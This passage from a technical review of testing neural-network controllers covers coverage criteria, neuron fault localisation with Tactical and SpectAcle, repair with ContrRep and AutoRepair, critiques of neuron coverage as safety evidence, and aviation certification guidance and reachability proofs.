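Neither the eight criteria nor the measures for recurrent networks, learned policies, signals and states account for late actions or missed deadlines, because their formulas have no term for when an action reached the plant. A tester can keep a separate count by listing the important manoeuvres, delay settings and miss patterns, and reporting how many combinations the suite has run. For example, with six manoeuvres and ten timing conditions, a suite that applies all ten conditions only to steady driving covers ten of the 60 combinations.

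Computing neuron coverage separately for runs with and without timing faults also helps. If a neuron meets a coverage criterion only in the delayed runs, the delay has probably put the plant in situations that the on-time tests never reached. The tester can then look for an input signal that produces the same situations without a delay.

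## Tracing a violation to neurons and repairing the controller

A failing run shows that the controller can violate its requirement, but not which part of the network is at fault. Lyu and colleagues adapted the eight criteria for Tactical, a method that ranks neurons by comparing their activity in failing and passing runs. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a statement is suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do.

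### From runs to suspicion scores

Tactical needs a test suite in which some runs fail and others pass. It works as follows:

1. Simulate every test and record the plant signals and neuron outputs.
2. Find τ, which is the start of the violation in a failing run and the end of a passing run.
3. For each neuron, check whether it meets the chosen criterion between the start of the run and τ.
4. Count the failing runs in which the neuron is active (a_f) or not active (n_f), and the passing runs in which it is active (a_p) or not active (n_p).
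5. Compute a score from the four counts and return the neurons with the highest scores.

Lyu and colleagues tried six formulas for the score, one of them in two variants. Tarantula worked best:

score = F / (F + P), with F = a_f / (a_f + n_f) and P = a_p / (a_p + n_p)

F is the share of failing runs in which the neuron is active, and P is the same share for passing runs. The table applies Tarantula and three of the other formulas to invented counts from 40 failing and 60 passing runs.

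| | Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 | Op2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 36 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 35.8 |
| Neuron 2 | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 39.0 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

Neuron 1 has a Tarantula score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.25) = 0.78. Neuron 2 is active in every run, so its activity doesn't distinguish failing runs from passing ones, and its score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Neuron 3 gets the highest possible score from one activation in a single failing run, which is a weakness of Tarantula.

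Op2, defined as a_f − a_p / (a_p + n_p + 1), was the worst formula in the experiments, and the example suggests why. The fraction, which accounts for passing runs, is always below 1, so it can only break ties between neurons with the same a_f. As a result, Op2 ranks the uninformative neuron 2 first.

Stopping at τ excludes neuron activity caused by the violation, but it also gives neurons less time to become active in failing runs. Suppose a harmless neuron has a 5% chance of meeting the criterion in each second. It will be active in 92% of passing runs that last 50 s, but in only 40% of failing runs that end at 10 s. Its Tarantula score is about 0.30, while a neuron active from the start of every run scores 0.5. Tactical doesn't correct for this difference. A tester can reduce it by cutting the passing runs at similar times.

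### How well Tactical found altered neurons

To measure accuracy, Lyu and colleagues needed controllers with known faults. They trained two networks for each of four plants and combined them with the requirements to get 12 correct benchmarks, each of which passed all of its 100 random tests. They then replaced one weight at a time with a random value from the range of the network's weights, and kept the altered controller if it passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They also merged these controllers to make versions with two or three faults, for a total of 3,504 faulty controllers.

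As in the comparison of settings, the accuracy score reflects how many altered neurons appear on the shortlists, and random selection scores about 0.10. The table shows results for four of the eight criteria, each with its best settings, averaged over all the formulas. The last row is a plain average over the 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Positive differential | Instant | Monotonic increase | Timed top-k | Random |
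|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel control, smaller network, fixed limit | 0.295 | 0.268 | 0.198 | 0.146 | 0.099 |
| Cruise control, larger network, recovery | 0.214 | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| Cruise control, smaller network, recovery | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Steam condenser, smaller network | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.282 | 0.335 | 0.101 |
| Steam condenser, larger network | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.169 | 0.101 |
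| Average of all 12 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.169 | 0.100 |

Positive differential activation had the highest score on seven of the 12 benchmarks and was the best overall, followed by instant activation and monotonic increase. Monotonic decrease, negative differential and timed top-k activation were the worst, although timed top-k ranked first in the benchmark counts on the *FalsifAI* poster. In the statistical comparison, every criterion beat random selection by a large margin.

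The ranking of the criteria changes from one benchmark to the next. Timed top-k was the best criterion on the smaller condenser network, and instant activation was best on the larger cruise control network with the recovery requirement. On the smaller cruise control network with the same requirement, three criteria scored below random selection. Four criteria, including positive differential activation, also scored below random selection on the larger condenser network, but by so little that they were at chance level.

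Instant activation ignores order and duration, yet its average is only 0.011 below the best time-aware criterion's and higher than those of the other six. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that neuron activity helps locate altered weights, but weak evidence that the timing of that activity helps.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that falling outputs are poor indicators because a neuron has less influence as its output falls. This explanation is doubtful for a controller, because a braking neuron that switches off too early can cause a collision. Monotonic decrease was also the second-best criterion on the smaller condenser network, with 0.311.

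Larger test suites gave better results, but the improvement was small even from 20 to 100 tests. If simulations are slow, a tester can start with a small suite.

### Counting executions instead of runs

Tactical records only a yes or no per neuron for each run. SpectAcle (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts individual executions and ranks weights instead of neurons. It also accounts for how strongly a weight affects the control action, which none of the eight criteria do.

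SpectAcle computes the forward impact of every weight at each execution. This is the weight's share of the input to its neuron, multiplied by the rate at which the control action changes with that neuron's output, ignoring signs. Suppose a neuron has two incoming connections that contribute 0.6 and −0.2. The first connection's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If a small rise in the neuron's output changes the acceleration by twice as much, the forward impact of the first connection's weight is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

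The k weights with the highest impact in each layer count as active for that execution. For each weight, SpectAcle counts the executions in which it is active and inactive in passing and failing runs, then applies the same kind of formula as Tactical. A weight that is influential for 100 executions thus counts more than one that is influential for a single execution.

SpectAcle also corrects for the shorter observation time in failing runs. If a 50-second run fails at 20 s, each of its executions counts 50/20 = 2.5 times. A weighted version gives more weight to executions closer to the violation. Before scaling, an execution at the start of a failing run counts 0.08, one halfway to τ counts 0.54, and one at τ counts 1.

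Lyu and colleagues tested SpectAcle on 6,067 faulty controllers with one to five altered weights, derived from 13 correct benchmarks, one of which used a recurrent network. Every version of SpectAcle clearly beat random selection, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one in 63% of comparisons and lost in 32%. With the Kulczynski2 formula, the highest score was 0.62 on the larger condenser network, where several of Tactical's criteria had been at chance level. The two tools' scores can't be compared directly, because Tactical is used to find neurons, SpectAcle is used to find weights, and the sets of faults differ.

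SpectAcle did not always outperform a simpler method that counts every weight with a nonzero impact as active. On the larger cruise control network with the recovery requirement, the simpler method scored 0.27, while SpectAcle's best version scored 0.22.

The best formula also changed, with Kulczynski2 performing best in SpectAcle and Tarantula worst. Tarantula probably did badly there because of the weakness that neuron 3 illustrates. SpectAcle ranks hundreds of weights, and many of them may reach the top k in only a few executions. If those executions are all in failing runs, Tarantula puts the weight at the top of the list. Fewer neurons are likely to be active so rarely at the low thresholds that suit Tactical.

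Most entries on a shortlist are false alarms. For a fuel controller with 675 weights, an average of 97% of the weights on SpectAcle's shortlists were unaltered. Even a perfect ranking would have averaged 91% unaltered weights, because a shortlist of up to 135 weights contains at most five altered ones. An engineer should therefore treat the list as a place to start looking.

### Repairing the suspicious weights

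Both methods pass their shortlists to ContrRep, a repair tool that Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. ContrRep searches for better values of the suspicious weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It maintains a population of candidate controllers, combines their weights to produce new candidates, and keeps those that pass more tests in the suite.

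In the Tactical study, repair raised the pass rate to 100% in all 18 cases. Twelve were controllers with altered weights, which had passed between 12% and 85% of the tests before repair. The other six were badly trained controllers with no artificial faults, which had passed between 53% and 89%. For SpectAcle, repair raised the pass rate to 100% in 11 of 12 cases and from 53% to 82% in the other.

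These pass rates come from the same 100 tests that guided the search, and neither paper reports results on unseen tests. A repaired controller may handle those 100 input signals and still fail on similar ones. The tests also determined which neurons were suspicious, so a fair check needs signals that were used in neither the search nor the selection of neurons.

The experiments also don't show that the shortlists mattered, because neither paper tried repairing the same number of randomly chosen neurons or weights. The search may have enough freedom to succeed with almost any selection. In a network with 15 neurons per layer, for example, six suspicious neurons give it 90 incoming weights to adjust. For SpectAcle, the researchers also picked the settings that found all the altered weights with the shortest list. A tester with a real fault can't do that, because they don't know which weights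 are faulty.

The original tests of ContrRep give this doubt some support. Lyu and colleagues altered ten weights in each of four controllers and gave the tool those weights, either alone or with two or four unaltered ones. The table shows the average share of tests passed over ten attempts.

| Controller | Before repair | Altered weights only | Two extra weights | Four extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
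| Cruise control, smaller | 20% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| Cruise control, larger | 24% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Fuel control, smaller | 52% | 71.6% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| Fuel control, larger | 35% | 72.9% | 43.8% | 59.6% |

For two of the controllers, adding weights that were not at fault to the search improved the repair. Lyu and colleagues explain that the search's population grew with the number of weights, so it tried more candidates. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the repaired weights were the faulty ones.

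In these experiments, ContrRep was also limited to changing each weight to between half and twice its current value. It therefore couldn't restore a weight whose sign the alteration had reversed, and had to compensate by changing other weights.

Repair can break behaviour that used to be correct. ContrRep maximises the total number of passing tests, so it accepts a repair that fixes two failing tests but breaks a passing one. It broke up to 36% of the previously passing tests on the larger fuel controller, but almost none on cruise control. A tester should report the newly failing tests as well as the overall pass rate.

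The search is slow. A population of 40 over 50 generations, as in the Tactical study, requires about 200,000 simulations with a suite of 100 tests. In the SpectAcle experiments, simulating 100 tests took 312 s on average, and at that speed the repair would take about a week. A faster version of ContrRep skips tests whose results it predicts from their robustness. For example, if a candidate controller fails a test that was close to passing, the tool counts the harder tests as failures too. Skipping tests cut the number of simulations by 43% to 84%, but usually gave a worse repair.

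### Correcting the actions and retraining

An earlier tool, *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023), changes the control actions in a failing run and then retrains the network on the corrected run, without looking for faulty neurons.

Suppose the ego car brakes too late and the gap becomes too short. AutoRepair finds when the violation begins and ends, then searches for a sequence of replacement actions that starts before the violation and satisfies the requirement with as small a change as possible. The original controller runs the car before and after that sequence. If the new run contains another violation, the tool repeats the process. Once the whole run is safe, the tool adds it to the training data.

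The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, and Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one. "Minimal margin" selects the correction that only just satisfies the requirement, "smallest change" the one closest to the original actions, and "random" any that works. They retrained on 10,000 runs and measured the share of safe runs in a separate set of 1,000.

| Controller | Original | Minimal margin | Smallest change | Random |
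|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, smaller | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control, larger | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control, smaller | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control, larger | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank, smaller | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank, larger | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Six of the 18 retrained controllers were less safe than the originals, and none of the three rules helped in every case. However, the drop in safety was visible before the final test. For each of the six original controllers, the rule that did best on the retraining runs also did best on the unseen runs. A tester can therefore try all three rules, choose one based on the retraining runs, and keep the unseen runs for a final check.

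AutoRepair's gains are smaller than the 100% reported in the Tactical and SpectAcle studies, but they are better evidence of repair because they come from unseen runs. They also involve faults that arose in training.

### A suspicious neuron may not be the cause

Suspicion scores measure correlation, and a neuron can be more active in failing runs without being at fault. An altered neuron changes the inputs of every neuron after it, so correct neurons in later layers may appear just as suspicious. Another reason is the feedback through the plant. Suppose one neuron makes the car brake hard when the gap is short. The gap is short before most violations, so the neuron is active in most failing runs even though it works correctly. Stopping at τ doesn't remove this effect, because the danger begins earlier. SpectAcle's weighted version may strengthen it by emphasising the last moments before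 the violation.

The scores can also miss a neuron that is inactive when it should be active. If a braking neuron is active in 4 of 40 failing runs and 48 of 60 passing runs, its Tarantula score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11, near the bottom of the list. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *SpectAcle* and leave it to future work. One simple remedy is to score inactivity with the same formula. The neuron is inactive in 90% of failing runs and 20% of passing runs, so its inactivity score is 0.82, higher than neuron 1's activity score.

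To establish a cause, the tester has to know what would have happened without it. Lyu and colleagues cite a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl with three conditions: the cause comes before the effect, the effect disappears if the cause is absent and everything else stays the same, and the cause includes nothing unnecessary. Looking only at executions before τ satisfies the first condition. Testing whether the violation disappears requires overriding the controller, which SpectAcle doesn't do. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) starts from models of this kind of causation, which use knowledge of the system to diagnose the events behind an outcome.

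AutoRepair overrides the controller's actions during an interval of a failing run. If the corrected run satisfies the requirement, different actions in that interval would have prevented the violation, but the run does not identify which neurons produced the wrong actions. A tester can test a neuron in a similar way by repeating a failing run with the same input signal while holding the neuron's output at its average from passing runs. If the violation disappears, the neuron contributed to it. Overriding any influential neuron may change the outcome, so the tester should repeat the test with randomly chosen neurons and compare how often the violation disappears.

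The choice of passing runs matters too. If the lead car brakes hard in most failing runs and gently in most passing ones, any neuron that responds to hard braking will look suspicious. For conventional controllers, *Search-based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) searches for a passing test that closely resembles the failing one. Pairing similar runs would also help with neural controllers, because fewer of the differences in neuron activity would come from the input signal.

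### Altered weights and real training faults

Lyu and colleagues drew the altered values from the network's existing range of weights for Tactical, and from a range 50% wider for SpectAcle, so that ordinary training could have produced them. Each value is plausible on its own, but it is unusual for a network to have one to five wrong weights and otherwise work. Training adjusts all the weights together, so if the training data contain too little hard braking, the resulting error may be spread over most of the network, with no short list of faulty neurons to find. ContrRep's developers state that they assume a few badly tuned components cause the failures.

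The weight counts in both studies include only the connections between hidden layers, so the injected faults appear to leave out the connections from the inputs and to the control action. A wrong weight in those connections could be just as harmful.

The experiments also exclude rare failures, since every altered controller failed at least 10% of its tests. A controller that fails one run in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests, and neurons can't be scored without a failing run. A falsification tool can supply failing runs, but they tend to resemble one another because the search refines the same few signals. Neurons that respond to such signals may then get high scores whether or not they are faulty.

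The six badly trained controllers in the Tactical study are more realistic, but nobody knows which of their neurons are faulty, so the researchers could test the shortlists only through repair. The abstract of a keynote at AST (2026), a software testing conference, still describes the practical reliability of fault localisation and repair methods for deep learning as an open question.

A more informative experiment would leave one manoeuvre, such as hard braking, out of the training data. The researchers could then repair the suspicious neurons in one copy of the controller and the same number of randomly chosen neurons in another, and compare the two copies on new runs that include the missing manoeuvre.

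## Judging a coverage figure as safety evidence

Suppose a supplier reports that 100 simulated runs of a cruise controller reached 92% timed neuron coverage and no run violated the requirement. A reviewer might take the 92% to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tests were varied | For the same number of runs, coverage rises when the runs include more kinds of manoeuvre |
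| The tests are good at finding faults | Among suites of equal size, those with higher coverage expose more faulty controllers |
| The system is safe | A proof for all allowed inputs, or enough passing runs drawn from realistic driving, with a simulator that matches the car |

If the tester drew the 100 passing runs at random from realistic driving, the failure rate is below 3% per run with 95% confidence. The 92% coverage figure isn't used in this calculation. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million passing runs, or nearly five years of simulated driving at 50 s per run. If the tester selected the runs to raise coverage, the 3% limit doesn't hold, because the runs are no longer a random sample of driving.

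### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the original neuron coverage on six image classifiers and two networks that output a steering angle from a camera image. They altered suites of 100 images with two standard attacks, which search for small changes that make the network err. They gave each attack an extra term that rewards evenly spread neuron activity and so tends to raise coverage. Varying the weight of this term and other settings produced 2,095 suites. For each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they computed the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images on which the attack succeeded.

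Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. These are the results for one digit classifier and one steering network:

| Network and attack | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner attack | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Digits, projected gradient descent | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Steering, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
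| Steering, projected gradient descent | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |

The correlations in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study suggest that coverage has no dependable relationship with the number of defects detected. They fit this better than the study's stronger conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Only one correlation was strongly negative, at −0.83, and the same digit classifier gave 0.76 with one attack and −0.16 with the other.

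The design also favours negative correlations, because giving more weight to the added coverage term leaves relatively less for causing errors. The attack's average success rate was 65% without the term and 35% at its highest weight. The experiment is good evidence against adding coverage as a goal to an attack, but weaker evidence on whether the better-covered of two ordinary suites finds more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they don't call neuron coverage useless.

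Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it skewed the outputs. After coverage rose by about 40% in one suite of digit images, the network classified 45% of them as "8", a digit that activates many neurons. A search for higher coverage on a controller could similarly fill the suite with one manoeuvre that activates many neurons at once, such as stop-and-go driving.

Other studies asked whether coverage helps to improve a network. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, generated images with a coverage-guided tool and retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the quality of the networks didn't rise with it, and a plain attack was more effective than the coverage-guided tool. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extended the comparison to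 more datasets and networks, with similar results. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found what its title states. (Robustness there means resistance to small changes in the input, not the margin by which a run satisfies an STL requirement.)

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that attacks, rather than coverage, found the faults reported in the early papers. Inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere, so a tool that searches for them will succeed whether or not it also tracks coverage. According to Guo and colleagues, the research group behind the 2019 paper also found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the rate of wrong answers on natural images.

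### Coverage as a measure of variety

The claim that the tests were varied has better support. Usman and colleagues measured 14 versions of coverage, counting different thresholds separately, on sets of digit images. They first increased the number of different digits in a set of 800 images from one to ten. They then replaced up to 10% of 1,000 ordinary images with adversarial ones. In a third experiment, the replacements had a small white square that made a sabotaged network classify any digit as a 7.

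| Change to the test set | Measures that rose |
|---|---|
| More kinds of digit | 11 of 14 |
| More adversarial images | 10 of 14 |
| More images with the hidden trigger | 5 of 14 |

Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 rose with adversarial images and fell with triggered ones. With a threshold of 0, it was 100% for every digit set, even the one with a single digit. Usman and colleagues scaled each measure's changes to a common range, so the counts show the direction of the changes but not their size.

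Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found a similar split in language models. Across 33 configurations of models, tasks and criteria, coverage tracked the spread of the inputs in 26 and the mix of categories in 30. To measure sensitivity to errors, they compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that just contained noise, and found that the first group added only 0.32% more coverage. Nearly all of the rise in coverage from the error-causing inputs therefore came from their being new, but without the noisy inputs for comparison it would have looked like sensitivity to faults. Using the activity of single neurons to guide test generation produced 3.35% or 4.56% more inputs that fooled the models (the paper gives both figures).

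If coverage mainly measures variety, it may be better to measure variety directly. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured it from features of the input images, without using the network's internals. Their best diversity measure was far better at revealing faults than the coverage criteria, and faster to compute. The input-space coverage in the FalsifAI experiments follows the same idea for controllers.

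### Newer criteria

Another response to the criticism is that the early criteria were too crude. NLC, the 2023 criterion based on how widely neuron outputs spread, also accounts for how the outputs in a layer vary together. Its inventors ranked several test suites by assumed quality and showed that NLC reproduced the ranking where older criteria didn't.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumed order, including the assumption that ordinary test images are better tests than slightly altered images that the network still classifies correctly. Of 101 deliberately damaged networks, the ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered images exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it contradicts the assumption that they must be worse. Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the NLC value in every network they examined,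 so the value depends little on the other layers.

They object more generally to equating coverage with fault-finding. A suite of only extreme cases can find many faults with low coverage, while a broad suite of ordinary cases can have high coverage and find none. They recommend judging a coverage criterion by real or injected faults, or by nested suites, where each contains all the tests of the one before. No comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet.

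In one study that Guo and colleagues review, surprise coverage, which compares neuron outputs with those on the training data, correlated with error detection but hardly at all with the variety of classes. Neuron coverage showed the opposite pattern. A single coverage percentage may therefore be unable to show both that the tests detect errors and that they cover a variety of classes.

### From images to controllers

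Most of this research used images, and none of the experiments above ran a network in a closed loop or measured a time-aware criterion. Even the steering networks received separate frames.

Some criticisms of neuron coverage also apply to coverage over consecutive executions. A neuron that stays above its threshold for a second counts as covered whether or not the car is braking correctly, and the result still depends on settings such as the threshold. Unnatural inputs are less of a problem for a controller, because the simulated physics produces the gaps and speeds that the network receives. A search can still produce unrealistic motion for the lead car, so the allowed signals need limits.

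A fault in the image studies is usually a wrong answer provoked by an attack, whereas a fault in a controller is a violated requirement, which may take dozens of executions to develop. Persistent activation might track such violations better than instant activation tracks wrong labels, but this would need to be tested separately. FalsifAI's results concern searches for violations and Tactical's concern the ranking of neurons, so neither paper resolves the question about finished suites of equal size.

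Researchers could use the faulty controllers from the Tactical study to test whether coverage predicts how many faulty versions a test suite exposes. They could draw many suites of five runs from the 100 tests, compute each suite's coverage on the correct controller, and count the faulty versions it exposes. Larger suites would make the task too easy, since twenty random runs have about a 90% chance of exposing a controller that fails 10 of the 100 tests, compared with about 40% for five runs. If coverage predicted the count for suites of five, and predicted it better than the variety of the input signals did, a high coverage figure would be evidence of good tests.

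### Uncovered code and uncovered neurons

Code coverage has a use in conventional safety-critical software even if, as critics of neuron coverage often argue, it too is a poor predictor of fault-finding. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. Level C software needs statement coverage. Level B also requires tests to exercise every outcome of each decision, and level A adds MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, needs no structural coverage.

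When code remains uncovered, the engineers must explain why. If a test or a requirement is missing, they add it. If the code serves no requirement, they remove it. If it is deliberately inactive in this version of the aircraft, they show that it can't run by accident. For example, if no test executes the line that applies full braking below a gap of 10 m, an engineer can look up the requirement for emergency braking and write a test for it.

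An uncovered neuron can't be traced to a requirement, because training doesn't assign neurons to requirements. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list this loss of traceability and the ease of reaching 100% code coverage among the main obstacles to approving neural networks in aircraft. Neuron coverage with a threshold, by contrast, is hard to bring to 100%. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 images of a standard digit test set covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

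According to Usman and colleagues, a neuron that no test covers is either insufficiently tested or unnecessary, in which case a developer could prune it. The developer can't tell which from the coverage figure. Pruning such neurons from a controller is risky, because a neuron that becomes active only in emergency braking would be among the first removed.

Reaching 100% may even require a failure. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer computes

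φ = max(0, speed − 0.5 × gap − 25)

with the speed in m/s and the gap in metres, and the requirement is that the gap is always at least 10 m and the speed at most 30 m/s. In a passing run, the expression after the comma is never more than 30 − 5 − 25 = 0. With a threshold of 0, only a run that violates the requirement can cover this neuron. A suite with 100% coverage would then be proof of a violation, and a safe controller could never reach that figure.

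Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to networks by checking whether a change in one neuron alone affects a neuron in the next layer. On TinyTaxiNet, the runway network, coverage under four versions of this measure ranged from 28% to 47%. The measure shares its name with the one required at level A, but an engineer can't trace an uncovered pair of neurons to a requirement any more easily than a single uncovered neuron.

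### What standards and guidance ask for

In aviation, the most developed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for helicopter and avionics companies, describe EASA's expectations for "learning assurance". Applicants must control the quality of their data, test the network on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, show that it withstands small disturbances, and quantify how well it generalizes to new inputs. Their account does not list neuron coverage among these objectives.

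EASA also restricted the first approvals to networks trained offline by supervised learning, and excluded components at the two most critical levels, A and B. A network trained offline to imitate an existing controller could meet the first condition, but the second would rule out networks in much of flight control.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a draft of its next concept paper, which EASA says extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. In a four-page overview for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The overview doesn't mention neuron coverage. It is too short for the omission to count as a rejection, but an applicant has no reason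 to expect that a coverage percentage could replace the evidence the overview lists.

EASA's process addresses behaviour over consecutive executions mainly at the level of the whole system. It combines a cycle of system design and verification with another for data and training. A requirement such as recovery within 5 s would belong to the system cycle, where engineers test the controller together with the plant. The overview also includes the question of how operators will detect declining performance after deployment, but over months of service rather than tenths of a second.

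The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, *WG-114* (EUROCAE), now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

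In the meantime, applicants and authorities agree case by case on what evidence is sufficient. Collins Aerospace reached such an agreement with the US Federal Aviation Administration for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The evidence included the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and the test results. Because the function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage, the case didn't settle what should replace it at higher levels.

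ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related functions of road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without such faults. A manufacturer who wants to use neuron coverage in a safety argument should first check the verification clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

### What a proof can add

Tests cover a finite number of starting states and signals, however well chosen. Formal verification of the closed loop can cover every state and signal within a given range, usually through reachability analysis. The tool begins with a set of states, such as all speeds from 30 to 30.2 m/s. For each execution, it computes a set that contains every action the network could choose, then a set that contains every state the plant could reach before the next execution. If none of the state sets includes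 an unsafe state, no run from the starting set can violate the requirement up to the last execution computed.

The sets are usually larger than necessary because exact ones take too long to compute. A ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative splits an exact calculation into two cases. With three such neurons per execution, there can be eight cases after one execution and about 10⁴⁵ after 50.

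Overestimates can also feed on themselves. Take the simple loop used earlier to explain delay, with an action of −5y for a deviation y and a control period of 0.1 s. For simplicity, y changes at the rate the action sets, so each execution halves it:

y + 0.1 × (−5y) = 0.5y

A deviation of at most 1 m shrinks to about 0.001 m after ten executions. A crude tool that ignores how the action depends on y uses only their ranges, −1 to 1 for y and −5 to 5 for the action. Its bound on the deviation is 1.5 m after one execution and 58 m after ten. A better tool keeps the dependence by representing the network as −5y plus an error of at most 0.1 m/s, and its bound after ten executions is 0.021 m.

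With the better description, we can prove that a loop that starts within 1 m of the target stays within 1 m at every later execution, because any deviation of up to 1 m leads to one of at most 0.51 m at the next execution. For a car with a neural controller, the hard part of such a proof is finding a set of states that the system can't leave.

Current benchmarks, such as the 100-neuron cruise control network, show the limits of the method. In the version that the verification competition used for years, the ego car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and then brakes, and the tools must prove that the ego car keeps its safe distance for 5 s, or 50 executions. Testers try to violate requirements that cover 50 s and let the lead car speed up and slow down freely. Tools that check a single execution can handle networks with many thousands of neurons, but in a closed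 loop they have to repeat the calculation at every execution, and the overestimates build up.

A failed proof doesn't mean the controller is unsafe, since the computed set may include an unsafe state that no run can reach. A falsification search can then look for a real violation. A successful proof applies only to the model of the plant, so it may not hold for the real system if the model has the wrong braking force or leaves out missed deadlines.

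Reachability analysis can also help explain uncovered neurons, because the tool computes limits on each neuron's output. If a neuron's upper limit stays at or below the threshold h for the whole period analysed, no run from the starting set can cover that neuron in that period. The tester can then leave it out of the denominator and give the reason, much as an engineer justifies inactive code.

### A reviewer's checklist

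A reviewer who receives the supplier's 92% coverage figure can ask for a random-testing baseline with the same computing budget, not just the same number of runs. If recording the neurons and computing coverage makes each simulation take 20% longer, the fair comparison for 100 guided runs is 120 random ones.

| Item | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The criterion, its h, k and Δ, and when the tester chose them | Results for one setting only |
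| Sampling period | The control period, the spacing of the log and the number of samples per window | The program counted simulator steps as executions |
| Number of runs | How many runs, how long, with which signal shapes and ranges | No account of discarded runs |
| Lowest robustness | The lowest value for each requirement, and the input signal that produced it | A positive margin smaller than the possible sampling error |
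| Growth of coverage | Total coverage after each run | A flat curve after the first few runs |
| Uncovered neurons | A list by layer, with the attempts to activate them and any proof that no run can | Neurons left out of the total without a reason |
| Baseline at equal cost | Coverage, violations and lowest robustness for random runs | No baseline, or one with simpler input signals |
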